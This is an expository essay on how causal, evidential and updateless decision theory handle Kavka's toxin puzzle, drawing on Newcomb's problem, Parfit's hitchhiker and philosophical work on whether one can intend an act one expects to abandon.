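# Causal, evidential and updateless decision theory on repeated offers that pay for an intention

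## What is the offer, and what do the three decision theories tell an agent to maximise?

Gregory Kavka, in *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), imagined a billionaire who pays a person a million dollars for intending to drink something unpleasant, whether or not she goes on to drink it. The case raises the question of how far people can choose their own intentions, which belongs to the philosophy of action, and the question of how an agent with given beliefs and preferences ought to choose, which belongs to decision theory. Causal, evidential and updateless decision theory are rival answers to the second question. Under causal decision theory, an agent should weigh what her act brings about; under evidential decision theory, what it indicates; and under updateless decision theory, what a general rule for acting was worth before she learned anything. John Pittard, in *Evil and God's Toxin Puzzle* (2018),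 constructed a version of the offer that the agent faces many times, and argued that causal decision theory mishandles it.

### Kavka's story

The billionaire puts a vial of toxin in front of the agent. Drinking it would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her $1,000,000 tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. By 10 a.m. she can check whether the money is in her account. The time for drinking comes hours later, so whether she drinks cannot affect the payment. The contract also allows her to take the money and change her mind.

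Doctor X's brain scanner detects whether the agent has the intention. She is certain that it works, so she has nothing to gain by pretending. The offer would be much easier to exploit with a less reliable machine. Wapner (2024) works through the case with a fallible lie detector and reports estimates that present methods are 70 to 80 per cent accurate. If the detector caught three liars in four, an agent who did not intend to drink could say that she did and collect $250,000 on average.

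Her son, a strategist at the Pentagon, proposes that she bind herself. She could make a promise to someone who would never release her from it, or arrange that, if she fails to drink, all her assets go to the political party she most dislikes or a hitman kills her. Any of these would give her a reason to drink unrelated to the billionaire's offer, which would make the intention easy to form. But the contract rules out outside incentives, hypnosis and any scheme for forgetting the relevant facts. A promise to herself might help if she never broke such promises, and Kavka stipulates that she sometimes does. She therefore has to form the intention while fully aware of her situation. Kavka concluded that a rational agent cannot do this, because she knows that by the afternoon she will have no reason to drink.

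The agent hopes to find that earlier recipients of the offer won the million when, and only when, they drank, but Kavka stipulates that no such record exists. She is the first to receive the offer or, in his alternative, past winners drank less often than past losers. Kavka mentions Newcomb's problem here, which is relevant because such a record would matter a great deal to an evidential decision theorist and not at all to a causal one.

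Kavka puts no price on the illness, beyond supposing that the agent would willingly go through it for a million dollars. A comparison of the theories needs a figure. Let M be the reward of $1,000,000, let c be the $10,000 that she would pay to avoid the day's illness, and let her value money in proportion to its amount. The four possible outcomes are then:

| | She drinks | She does not drink |
|---|---|---|
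| She intended to drink at midnight | M − c = $990,000 | M = $1,000,000 |
| She did not intend to drink at midnight | −c = −$10,000 | $0 |

Two comparisons together make the puzzle compelling. In each row, not drinking is better by $10,000. But an agent who intends to drink and does so finishes $990,000 ahead of one who neither intends to drink nor drinks.

### The origin in nuclear deterrence

The story came out of a conversation between Kavka and the philosopher Tyler Burge about Kavka's earlier paper on nuclear threats. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka, 1978) considers a superpower, N, whose leaders see the threat of retaliation as their only reliable protection against a nuclear attack. They expect the threat to work if they really intend to carry it out, and they fear that leaks or spies would expose a bluff. Yet if the attack came, retaliation would kill many millions of innocent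 people, and the leaders know they would have conclusive moral reasons to hold back.

Kavka argued that in such a case it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. This contradicts the principle that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong, which he found, at least implicitly, in Aquinas, Kant, Sidgwick and others. He suggested that the principle looks obvious because an intention normally matters only through the act that follows from it. But some intentions also have what he called "autonomous effects", which do not depend on anyone performing the act. A deterrent threat, for example, is useful because of its effect on the rival's behaviour. N's leaders can therefore have excellent reasons to want the intention while strongly wanting never to act on it.

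The million dollars in the toxin story is an autonomous effect of this kind, and a very clean one, since the contract spells it out. Two things have changed, however. The morality has gone: all that counts against drinking is a day of being sick. And the intention no longer has a condition attached. N's leaders intend to retaliate *if* the enemy attacks, and if their threat succeeds, the occasion never arises. The afternoon with the vial arrives whatever happens at midnight. Kavka offered the toxin case as evidence that his conclusions about deterrence might extend to unconditional intentions too. (Pittard's version puts a condition back, by letting a coin toss decide whether the agent ever faces the vial.)

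### Effects and evidence

Decision theorists usually evaluate an option by its expected utility, which is the average value of its outcomes across the states the world might be in, weighted by how likely each state is. This method fails if the states depend on the option and the agent ignores that. In an example from the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a student notices that she will have more fun if she does not study, whether she passes her exam or fails. She concludes that she should not study, forgetting that studying makes her more likely to pass.

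Suppose she has a 90 per cent chance of passing if she studies and a 20 per cent chance if she does not. On the textbook's scale, passing without fun is worth 1 and failing without fun −8, while passing with fun is worth 5 and failing with fun −2. Studying has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has one of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study. Causal and evidential decision theorists agree about her, because studying is a sign of passing only because it helps cause it. They disagree about cases where an act is a sign of something it does not cause.

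Under **causal decision theory** (CDT), the agent chooses the act A with the highest value of

U(A) = Σ P(K)·u(A, K).

The formula appears in this form in Joyce's *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (2009), and the idea behind it goes back to a 1981 paper by David Lewis. Each K is a "dependency hypothesis", a complete account of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does now. For the student, one hypothesis is that she will pass if she studies and fail otherwise; another is that she will pass either way. P(K) is the agent's present confidence in the hypothesis, and u(A, K) is the value to her of doing A if K is true. Because P(K) is the same for every act, what an act would merely reveal about the world does not affect the sum. The agent therefore picks the act with the best expected effects.

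Under **evidential decision theory** (EDT), she chooses the act with the highest value of

V(A) = Σ P(S | A)·u(A, S).

Here S ranges over states of the world, and P(S | A) is the probability of S given that she does A. This probability can differ between acts even when the acts don't influence the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin of unknown bias. Heads on the first toss makes heads on the second more probable, though the first toss doesn't affect the second. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who distinguished U from V in 1978, described V as measuring an act's value as news. The agent picks the act she would be gladdest to learn she had chosen. One attraction of EDT is that it needs no account of causation, which philosophers have found hard to define.

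Causal and evidential decision theory recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960 and Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor with an excellent record has already predicted her choice, and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if the prediction was that she would take only that box.

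The causal calculation does not require a figure for the predictor's accuracy. Let p be the agent's present probability that the million is in the box. Taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is therefore worth $1,000 more whatever p is, because her choice cannot change what the predictor has already done.

For the evidential calculation, suppose she is 95 per cent confident that the prediction is correct. Taking one box is then worth 0.95 × $1,000,000 = $950,000, and taking both is worth 0.05 × $1,001,000 + 0.95 × $1,000 = $51,000. With these stakes, taking one box has the higher evidential expected value whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05 per cent.

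Those who favour taking one box point out that people who do so tend to leave with a million. Causal decision theorists answer that these people were lucky in what the predictor put before them, and did not get rich by choosing well. The textbook compares them with business-class passengers, who are richer on average than economy passengers, though nobody gets rich by flying business class. Causal decision theorists add that a friend who had seen inside the opaque box would advise taking both boxes, whatever she saw. Philosophers still disagree after more than fifty years.

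### Acts, intentions and policies

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a partial reconciliation. A causal decision theorist may grant that someone who expects to meet the predictor should cultivate a disposition to take one box, since having that disposition beforehand would lead the predictor to supply the million. She can still maintain that taking one box is irrational when the moment comes. She evaluates the disposition and the act separately, much as Kavka's agent has a million-dollar reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink.

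In the toxin story, drinking is an *act*, which the agent can do or refrain from doing that afternoon. The *intention* is a state of mind that she either has or lacks at midnight. Kavka took intentions to be dispositions to act that are based on the agent's reasons for acting, so they are only partly a matter of will. If they were commands that people give themselves, he observed, she would only have to issue the command on time. A *policy* is a rule that specifies what to do in each situation the agent might face, including situations that never arise. For example, "If someone offers me the toxin, I drink it" can be part of a person's policy even if nobody ever offers it to her.

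The distinction affects what the formulas apply to. On a common view, the principle of maximising utility covers only options that the agent can adopt at will and immediately. Drinking is such an option. A series of choices over several days is not, and on this view it counts as rational if each choice in it is rational at the time. If Kavka is right about what intentions are, it is doubtful that an intention is such an option either. So the large sum in the top row of the table does not by itself show that an agent following CDT or EDT should intend to drink, because she may not be able to adopt that intention at will.

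### Choosing a policy in advance

**Updateless decision theory** (UDT) makes the policy the thing to be chosen. Its inventor, Wei Dai, set out the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates the post to 13 August 2009 and notes that the name came later. Dai framed the problem for a computer program that knows its own source code and has to decide what output to give for the input that it has received. In Dai's first version the program picked the best output for that one input. A revision, known as UDT1.1, compares whole policies, and McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote out the procedure. In notation close to that of the other two formulas, the agent looks for the policy f with the highest value of

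EU(f) = Σ P₀(E; f)·u(E).

E is a complete history of how things might go. P₀(E; f) is the probability, by the agent's starting beliefs, that E would be the history if she followed policy f. She works out the best policy before using any information about her situation. When she gets the information, she does what that policy prescribes for it, with no new calculation, because the information does not change her ranking of the policies.

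An example from LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* shows why the revision was necessary. Someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result, and lets her choose between $10 and $20, but she gets nothing if a simulation shows that she would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. Suppose she decides each case separately, and thinks that in the other case she would choose $10 with probability q, whatever she does in this one. Choosing $10 is then worth 10q and choosing $20 is worth 20(1 − q), so she chooses $10 whenever q is above two thirds. An agent who compares policies chooses "always $20", which yields $20, because "always $10" yields $10 and a mixed policy yields nothing.

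UDT resembles EDT in that Dai's agent considers both the causal effects of her decision and a predictor's forecast of it, which she treats as varying with her choice. How to assign probabilities to the consequences of one's own decision procedure is an unsolved problem, and Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition" that supplies them. Updateless and evidential agents both take one box in Newcomb's problem, so a different case is needed to tell them apart.

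*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), which defends a close relative of updateless decision theory, discusses an offer that Derek Parfit devised. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and will take her to the city if she is going to pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce payment but can detect a lie with 99 per cent accuracy, and being left behind would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, a causal agent keeps the money because paying would bring her no further benefit. An evidential agent also keeps it, because she already knows that she is safe and learning that she had paid would tell her only that she had lost $1,000. Both can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly say that she will pay.

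An updateless agent evaluates each policy by its expected value at the start. If the driver judges correctly 99 times in 100, the expected cost is $10,990 for a policy of paying (0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000) and $990,000 for a policy of not paying (0.99 × $1,000,000). So she pays even after she has reached the city safely.

The toxin offer also puts the benefit before the sacrifice. But the driver wants the $1,000, while the billionaire does not care whether anyone drinks. He pays the agent for intending at midnight to drink, and expressly allows the agent to abandon that intention in the morning. Which of the three theories would leave its follower with the million if he made the offer once, and which if he made it repeatedly?

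## Can a rational agent form an intention that pays only for being formed?

Kavka thought that a rational agent could not form the intention to drink. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, set out the reasoning in numbered steps. Slightly shortened, they are:

1. By tomorrow afternoon the money will either be in her account or not, whatever she does then.
2. So she will have no good reason to drink, and a substantial reason not to, namely the pain.
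3. She knows this tonight.
4. Nobody can intend to do what she believes she will have no good reason to do and a substantial reason not to do.
5. So she cannot intend tonight to drink, and she cannot win the money.

The contract fixes when the agent is paid, and the agent is clear-headed by stipulation. A critic's two main options are therefore to find a good reason for drinking that does not depend on its consequences, or to deny that people can intend only what they expect to have reason to do.

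Kavka supported the claim about what people can intend by comparing intention with belief. Evidence constrains what people can believe, and in his view reasons for acting constrain what they can intend in the same way. Heuer (2018), in *Reasons to Intend*, gives an example about belief. Someone might improve her chances of getting an attractive job by believing that Donald Trump is a good president. She may well want to believe it, but she cannot form the belief for that reason.

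The parallel between intention and belief is loose because a person facing two equally good restaurants can simply pick one and so intend to go there, while a person whose evidence is evenly balanced cannot pick a belief that way. This difference does not help the toxin agent, whose reasons for acting are not balanced.

### From the intention to the act

According to Levy, the most popular reply is that drinking is rational because intending to drink was rational. This reply relies on what he calls the Rational Action Principle: if it is rational to intend to do something later in the circumstances one expects, and those circumstances come about, then it is rational to do it, whatever one prefers by then. Defenders of the reply grant that drinking has no good consequences. But they point out that a past event, such as a promise, can give someone a reason to act, and they say last night's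 rational intention does too.

Levy accepts that the intention is rational but denies that this makes the act rational. Usually an intention makes sense because the act does, as when someone intends to see the dentist. But the intention to drink makes sense only because it earns the million, and drinking earns nothing. He adds that the intention could be rational but impossible to form, so accepting that it is rational does not refute Kavka either.

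One defence of the principle treats the intention as a promise the agent makes to herself. Levy replies that such a promise would not bind her morally, because she made it purely for gain, it affects nobody else, and her earlier self already has what she wanted from it. At most she has a practical obligation, which exists only to serve her interests, and not drinking serves them better. He also rejects David Gauthier's defence, that she should judge the act as part of her most profitable plan. Levy argues that the best plan may contain a step that is irrational when she comes to take it, which he calls "rational irrationality".

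Everyday life offers some evidence for the other side. In *How can intentions make actions rational?*, Mintoff imagines offering someone $30 now to mow his lawn while he is away for ten weeks. A rational person could sincerely agree and take the money. If she then mowed the lawn because she had intended to, few people would call her irrational, even though she would get no further payment for it. Forming the intention seems to have made the mowing rational.

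However, she has also promised someone who wants the grass cut and has paid for it, which gives her a reason to mow whatever one thinks about intentions. The billionaire does not care whether the agent drinks. To support the Rational Action Principle, the example would have to work with a neighbour who did not care whether anyone cut the grass, and it is much less obvious that a person should spend ten weeks mowing for him.

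### A man who can win the money

Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, questioned the claim about what people can intend. He agreed that the agent has a reason to intend to drink and no reason to drink. He then supposed that the billionaire pays only someone who is convinced at midnight that she will have no reason to drink the next day, and looked for a person who could win the money on those terms.

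In his example, an evil genius makes sure that a man called Ted drinks any nearby non-lethal toxin, by trickery if necessary, unless Ted is going to drink it deliberately. When the billionaire's offer arrives, Ted reasons that he will be ill whatever happens, so he may as well intend to drink and get paid. With the figures used here, he ends up with $990,000 if he has the intention and loses $10,000 if he does not.

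Mele saw a difficulty in this case, because Donald Davidson and others held that people do something intentionally only if they do it for a reason. Ted has no reason to drink, so it seems that he should expect to drink only unintentionally, and it is hard to see how anyone could intend to do something they expect to do unintentionally. Mele therefore added that Ted never loses an intention unless he deliberately abandons it for a reason. Abandoning the intention to drink would not spare Ted the illness, so he has no reason to abandon it. He will still have it in the afternoon and will act on it. His options are to drink intentionally or unintentionally, which are otherwise equally good, and the million decides between them as a coin toss would.

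If Ted can win, an intention does not have to be based on a reason for the act. Mele concluded that ordinary people fail because they know they will have no reason to drink and so are sure they will not try. He held that nobody can intend to do something they are sure they will not try to do. In his view, Ted's intention is rational at midnight but neither rational nor irrational by the afternoon, when the money is in the bank.

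The barrier the ordinary agent faces could be rational or metaphysical, a distinction Rudy-Hiller (2019) draws in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*. Someone who violates a rational constraint on intention is irrational, but she might still acquire the intention, for example through hypnosis. A metaphysical constraint is part of what it is to be an intention, so a state of mind that violates it is not an intention, and Doctor X's scanner should not detect one.

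Rudy-Hiller thinks the barrier is metaphysical. He accepts that Ted can win, and he adds that weak-willed people, and people who knowingly pursue something bad, often intend acts they do not think justified. But he asks why the ordinary agent is so sure that she will not try, and answers that she cannot see what would move her to. On his principle, a person cannot intend an act if she believes that, when the time comes, she will have no motive that could explain her doing it intentionally. The motive need not be a good one, since a murderer's motive can explain the killing without justifying it.

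On this account, Ted's motive is simply that he has the intention and no reason to drop it. But Rudy-Hiller allows that people sometimes do things out of sheer wilfulness, merely because they had decided to, so why can't an intention supply its own motive for everyone else? The difference must be that the ordinary agent will have a good reason to drop her intention once she has the money, and expects to drop it. So his account and Mele's exclude her for much the same reason, which is that she foresees that she will refuse.

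Whether this makes the intention irrational or impossible matters for decision theory. If it were only irrational, she could still form the intention and collect the money, and an agent who cared only about consequences might accept being criticized as irrational. If it is impossible, she does not have that option.

### Reasons of the wrong kind

Kavka said that the agent has "every reason (or at least a million reasons)" to intend to drink. Some philosophers would say she has none. Heuer explains the disagreement by separating standard from non-standard reasons. A standard reason for a belief is evidence that it is true, and a standard reason to intend an act is a reason to do it. A non-standard reason comes from the value of having the belief or intention itself, and the billionaire's million is an example. Nishi Shah defends the strict view that only reasons to do an act are reasons to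 intend it. On this view, the million is a reason to *want* the intention, or to hire a hypnotist if the contract allowed it, but not a reason to intend.

In *The Use of Reasons in Thought*, Hieronymi defends an account of reasons that would explain this result. She takes a reason to be a consideration that bears on a question, while others take it to be one that counts in favour of an attitude. Intending to drink settles the question of whether to drink, and a payment that will arrive whether or not one drinks does not bear on that question.

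People do seem to form intentions for the sake of having them, contrary to the strict view. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, mentions someone who is anxious about a choice and makes a decision just to calm her mind. Rudy-Hiller collects several more cases from the literature, including one in which a person intends to help somebody later because sincerely saying so is the only way to get that person's help now.

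The anxious person's case does not show that the benefits of having an intention could be enough reason to form it when nothing favours the act. She presumably has some reason to carry out whichever plan she chooses, and peace of mind gives her a further reason to choose tonight. The exchange of help is closer to the toxin offer, but the two people may also have made an agreement, in which case the doubts about Mintoff's lawn apply here too.

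Mark Schroeder, in *The Ubiquity of State-Given Reasons* (2012), also attacked the distinction by considering reasons *against* intentions and beliefs. A weather forecast due this evening is a good reason not to settle tomorrow's plans at lunchtime, though it does not count against any of the plans. So a reason can concern the state of mind rather than the act and still be of the right kind. McHugh and Way propose a more radical revision, on which reasons for action derive from reasons for intention. This reverses Kavka's order, so anyone who accepts it needs another way to avoid counting the million as a reason to drink.

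Philosophers have not settled the question, and Semerani (2025) took it up again in a conference talk, *Intentions, action, and reasons. A new look at the Toxin Puzzle*. Both camps can agree that the agent cannot form the intention directly from the thought of the money. They disagree about whether the money gives her a genuine reason to form it. If it does, being perfectly rational can leave a person unable to do what she has most reason to do. If it doesn't, her position is no stranger than that of the job-seeker who cannot make herself admire the president.

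### Decisions as options

The formulas of decision theory do not distinguish standard from non-standard reasons, so whether the million counts depends on what the agent's options are. If she can choose only between drinking and not drinking, the payment is fixed whichever she chooses. The payment is an effect of her choice if forming an intention is one of her options.

Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, argues that a person's options are always decisions. In one of his examples, a hiker named Jane comes to a fast-flowing creek. She is able to wade across, and that would be best, but she seriously doubts that she can. It would be odd to call her irrational for turning back, so her options cannot simply be the acts she is able to perform. They also cannot be the acts she *believes* she is able to perform, because if she wrongly believed she could cross, it might follow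 that she ought to do something she cannot do.

Hedden requires an option to be something that the agent can do and believes she can do. He also requires that anyone with the same beliefs and desires have the same options. He argues that only decisions meet all these conditions, so Jane should evaluate *deciding to wade across*. Bales (2018), in *Intentions and instability*, takes the natural next step of saying that making a decision is the same thing as forming an intention.

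One of Hedden's cases is close to the toxin offer, except that a decision is punished, whereas the billionaire rewards one. A person would like to stay at home on Sunday but believes that God punishes anyone who decides to skip church, though not anyone who oversleeps. If the option is staying at home, its expected value may be quite high because it is an average that includes the harmless case of oversleeping. If the option is *deciding* to stay at home, she has to count the punishment in full.

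Suppose, then, that forming the intention is an option, and let d be the probability that the agent would go on to drink if she formed it. Under causal decision theory its value is

U(intend) = M − d·c.

Intending to drink is worth $990,000 if the agent would certainly drink, $995,000 if there is an even chance that she would, and $1,000,000 if she would certainly refuse. Not intending to drink, and then not drinking, is worth nothing. Intending is therefore better by at least $990,000, and its advantage grows as she becomes less likely to drink.

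But she may not be able to decide to drink. Hedden uses Michael Bratman's account, on which a person can decide to do something if and only if she does not believe that her decision would be ineffective. He takes Kavka's puzzle to support that account. The toxin agent believes that if she decided to drink, she would reconsider the next day and refuse. So deciding to drink is not one of her options, and the causal calculation can rank only her other possible decisions. An agent who is confident that d is low cannot form the intention, even though it is most valuable when d is low.

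Hedden's treatment of procrastination shows how unusual it is for an intention to pay only for being formed. A professor would do best to accept an invitation to write an article and then write it, but she believes that she would never get round to writing it. Hedden says that deciding to accept and write is not an option for her, so she ought to decline. Whether she has that option hardly matters, because even if she could make the decision, she would expect to end up with angry editors and no article. By contrast, an intention to drink pays just as well if the agent abandons it the next morning, so whether she is paid depends on whether she can form it.

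Hedden mentions a more permissive view of which decisions a person can make, which he traces to Elizabeth Anscombe. On this view, a prisoner on his way to interrogation can decide not to betray his comrades, though he knows that he will crack under torture. This may be a counterexample to Bratman's account, but it is of limited use to the toxin agent, because the prisoner expects to try and fail, while she expects not to try.

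Schwarz's proposal is more helpful to her. It counts a decision as available if some possible variation in the agent's beliefs and desires would lead her to make it. Someone who wanted a day in bed would decide to drink the toxin, so the decision looks available to the toxin agent too. If it is, causal decision theory implies that she ought to make it. Kavka could answer that this shows only what a person with different desires could do. But the test has some plausibility, because people who are firmly against doing something usually still have the option of doing it, in the sense that they would do it if they wanted to.

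Schwarz also objects that something outside the agent, such as a demon monitoring her brain, could prevent her from making a decision, so her beliefs and desires do not determine which decisions she can make. *Options must be external* (2020) extends such cases and concludes that Hedden's requirements together leave everyone with no options. It proposes dropping the requirement that people with the same beliefs and desires have the same options. This would not help the toxin agent, because an option would still have to be something she is able to do.

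### Changing one's mind

If the agent cannot form the intention because she expects that she will not act on it, it matters whether she is right to expect that. On the account that Bales takes from Bratman and Richard Holton, a person who intends to do something will do it by default, unless she reconsiders and revises the intention. Once she is reconsidering, she should give up the intention if it would be irrational to form it now, and causal decision theory can settle whether it would be. But people usually reconsider, or fail to, out of habit rather than by decision, and Bales holds that causal decision theory does not evaluate habits.

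While defending causal decision theory against a counterexample by Andy Egan, Bales proposed a rule of thumb for which habits are rational. It compares two quantities. The *initial stakes* are how bad the agent thinks it would be to abandon the intention later, judged when she forms it. The *later stakes* are how bad she thinks it would be to keep the intention, judged when she might reconsider. A rational agent reconsiders if the later stakes are much greater than the initial stakes, and does not if they are much smaller. If the two are similar, either is permissible.

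For example, Gareth knows that drink makes him careless about driving, so he resolves while sober not to drive home after more than two beers. He thought then that lives were at stake, but now that he is drunk, he thinks that keeping the resolution will be slightly inconvenient. He should not reconsider it. Intan also resolves while sober not to dance, to avoid embarrassment. If she comes to think after a few drinks that letting go for once would be good for her, she may reconsider, but she doesn't have to.

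In the toxin case, Bales's rule leads the agent to reconsider her intention. At midnight, she sees nothing bad in abandoning it the next day, since she would keep the money and avoid the illness. By the afternoon, she thinks that keeping the intention would cost her $10,000, so the later stakes are much greater. When she reconsiders, causal decision theory favours refusing, and she revises the intention. She can work all this out at midnight, and on Bratman's account that prevents her from forming the intention. The million dollars was not at stake at midnight in the way that lives were for Gareth, because it depended on her forming the intention, and the initial stakes include only what she would lose by abandoning it.

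Bales separately argues against forming intentions that one expects to revise, because doing so wastes effort. In Bales's case, forming the intention has no benefit of its own, so the agent does better to settle on her final choice at once. The argument does not apply to the toxin case, where forming the intention earns $1,000,000. If forming and revising the intention took $100 worth of effort, she would still gain $999,900.

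Under a competing rule of thumb, which Bales calls FORESIGHT, a rational agent does not reconsider an intention because of changes that she anticipated when she formed it. The toxin agent anticipated everything, so if she followed this rule she would not reconsider, and would drink by default. She could foresee that as well, so nothing would stop her from forming the intention, and she would finish with $990,000.

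Bales argues that the rule about stakes should win when the two conflict, and supports this with one case, adapted from Gauthier. A young boy, Charlie, finds girls uninteresting, learns that he will probably feel differently when he is older, and resolves never to date them. When he does feel differently, he should surely reconsider, even though he saw the change coming. But Charlie has acquired new desires, while the toxin agent wants what she wanted at midnight, and the only relevant change is that the billionaire has paid her. She may still be right to reconsider, but Charlie's case does not show that she is. And if Bales is right that causal decision theory does not evaluate habits, an agent who habitually never reconsiders a settled matter can drink the toxin without making any choice that is irrational under the theory.

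## What do causal and evidential decision theory advise when the offer is made once?

Most people would reconsider whether to drink once the vial was in front of them. An agent who does so must choose what to intend at midnight and whether to drink in the afternoon. She foresees the second choice when she makes the first.

### The value of intending at midnight

Suppose for the moment that she can form the intention if she chooses to. Its causal value is M − d·c, where d is the probability that she would go on to drink. The evidential calculation has the same form:

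V(intend) = M − P(drink | intend)·c.

Not intending to drink has a value of zero under both theories, provided she would not drink a toxin she had never meant to drink. The theories agree at midnight because the intention causes the payment and is therefore also evidence of it.

The two theories could assign slightly different probabilities to drinking. An agent who found herself forming the intention might take it as a sign that she had always been stubborn, which would raise the evidential probability but not the causal one. This difference cannot change the ranking, because the illness costs only $10,000 and the intention is therefore worth at least $990,000 on both theories.

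Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, built a model of the midnight choice that includes what the agent tells the examiner. She either intends to drink or does not, and she either reports this truthfully or lies. In his worked example the illness costs $100,000, ten times the figure used here. The detector catches 80 per cent of lies and accepts 90 per cent of true statements. The expected values are:

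| | She tells the truth | She lies |
|---|---|---|
| She intends to drink | $800,000 | $700,000 |
| She does not intend to drink | $100,000 | $200,000 |

Someone who intends to drink but denies it collects the money when the detector detects her lie. The best option is to intend to drink and say so. With a perfect detector and an illness costing $10,000, intending to drink is worth $990,000 whatever she says, and not intending to is worth $0.

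Wapner nevertheless counts the model as a failure because it identifies the best option without showing that a rational person can take it. Like Kavka, he thinks that she cannot honestly intend to drink. He advises her to lie and hope that the detector misses it, which is worth $200,000 in his example. He compares her to a golfer who knows that an injury will prevent the follow-through. Although the follow-through cannot affect a ball that has already left the club, such a golfer could not make the right swing.

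Wapner concludes from the failure that mathematical models of mental states have limits, but a narrower explanation seems sufficient. The top row of his table subtracts the full disutility of the illness, which amounts to setting d at 1, so the model treats intending and drinking as a single choice, while Kavka's contract separates them. The model needs a second choice, in the afternoon, and a rule that the agent cannot intend what she is sure she will refuse to do.

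### The afternoon, with the balance known

By 10 a.m. the agent has checked her account and knows whether she has the money. Her choice to drink or refuse doesn't change that. Leaving the money aside, drinking has a utility of −c and refusing has a utility of 0.

A causal agent refuses because drinking would make her ill and bring about nothing good. An evidential agent also refuses, because she has already seen the balance. P(paid | drink) and P(paid | refuse) are both 1 if the money is there and both 0 if it is not, so drinking would indicate only that she was about to be ill.

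Either agent can work this out at midnight and conclude that d is zero. The intention would then be worth the full million, but on Bratman's account an agent cannot form an intention that she is certain to abandon. So neither agent forms the intention or receives the million. The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker case leaves both agents in the desert for a similar reason.

### An afternoon without a bank statement

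Now change one detail. The bank is closed, and the agent must decide about the vial before she can find out whether the billionaire has paid her. This makes no difference to a causal agent. If p is her present probability that the money is there, drinking is worth pM − c and refusing is worth pM, so she refuses. For an evidential agent the values are

V(drink) = P(paid | drink)·M − c

V(refuse) = P(paid | refuse)·M

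and she drinks if

P(paid | drink) − P(paid | refuse) > c/M = 0.01.

If she thinks payment is 90 per cent likely given that she drinks and 60 per cent likely given that she refuses, drinking is worth $890,000 and refusing $600,000. Drinking would still be worth more if the two probabilities differed by just over one percentage point. In effect she faces Newcomb's problem with $10,000 in the transparent box, where refusing the toxin corresponds to taking both boxes. Burgess, in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, also notes that in both puzzles a person can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to do it.

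The record that Kavka's agent hoped to find would matter to an evidential decision theorist. If all the past recipients who drank had been paid, and none of the others had, drinking would be excellent evidence of payment.

In Kavka's alternative, past winners drank less often than past losers, which would give an evidential agent a further reason to refuse. Suppose that 50 people won and 50 lost, and that 10 of the winners and 20 of the losers drank. Then 10 of the 30 drinkers had won, against 40 of the 70 who refused. Going by that record, drinking would lower the agent's probability of payment from 57 to 33 per cent. If she is the first recipient, she has no such record and must rely on what she knows about herself.

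Under Kavka's timetable, an evidential agent sees her bank balance before she decides whether to drink. Even the record she hoped for, however closely it showed drinking and winning going together for other people, would therefore not lead her to drink. Refusing could not make her doubt a million dollars that she had already seen in her account.

### Paying not to know

If an evidential agent expects to drink while the balance is hidden but to refuse once she has seen it, she can form the intention only if it stays hidden. Strangely, she would therefore pay a good deal at midnight to keep the bank closed.

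Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, describe a close parallel called "Optional Newcomb", in which the experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays them $1. An evidential agent who knew the contents would take both boxes whatever they were, and a reliable predictor would have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. If she does not know the contents, she will take one box and probably find $1 million in it, so she pays the $1.

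Lewis charged that a theory that ignores causation recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". Drinking the toxin to improve one's opinion of an unseen bank balance seems a fair example. Isaacs and Levinstein agree with the charge but do not think Newcomb's problem establishes it, because functional decision theory also recommends taking one box, without treating the act as news. Optional Newcomb does not trouble them much either, since the dollar stops the agent's later self from making a choice she already regrets.

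Their own counterexample concerns a captive who will be tortured if a hidden coin has landed tails. He can pay $1 to rig a warning light, which makes the light less informative and does not prevent the torture. They argue that an evidential agent pays, while causal and functional agents do not, though they admit that the argument depends on a disputed view about how to update beliefs when one may have lost memories. The toxin offer with the bank closed is more like Optional Newcomb. Drinking in the afternoon achieves nothing, but an agent who could count on herself to drink could have formed the intention at midnight.

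Keeping the balance hidden helps her only if drinking would still tell her something about the payment. It is doubtful that it would.

### What the agent already knows about her own mind

The payment depends only on whether she intended at midnight to drink. If she remembers whether she did, she already knows whether the money is in the bank. Drinking then gives her no new information about the payment, so an evidential agent refuses to drink even with the bank closed.

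This is a version of the "tickle defence", which philosophers developed to reconcile evidential decision theory with the verdicts of causal decision theory. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, explains it with a gene that causes both lung cancer and a liking for cigarettes, where smoking itself does not cause cancer. A naive evidential agent abstains, because smoking would be evidence that she has the gene. But if the gene can affect her choice only by making her want to smoke, then noticing that desire (the tickle) already gives her the evidence, and smoking adds none. She may as well smoke if she enjoys it.

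Ellery Eells generalised the argument. He assumed that anything which influences a rational agent's choice does so through her beliefs and desires. Let T be a full description of those beliefs and desires, C the common cause, and A the act. Then

P(A | T & C) = P(A | T & not-C).

Once she knows T, the cause makes the act no more likely, so the act is no evidence of the cause or of anything else the cause produces. If S is the state she cares about, such as having cancer or having a million dollars, then P(S | A & T) = P(S | T).

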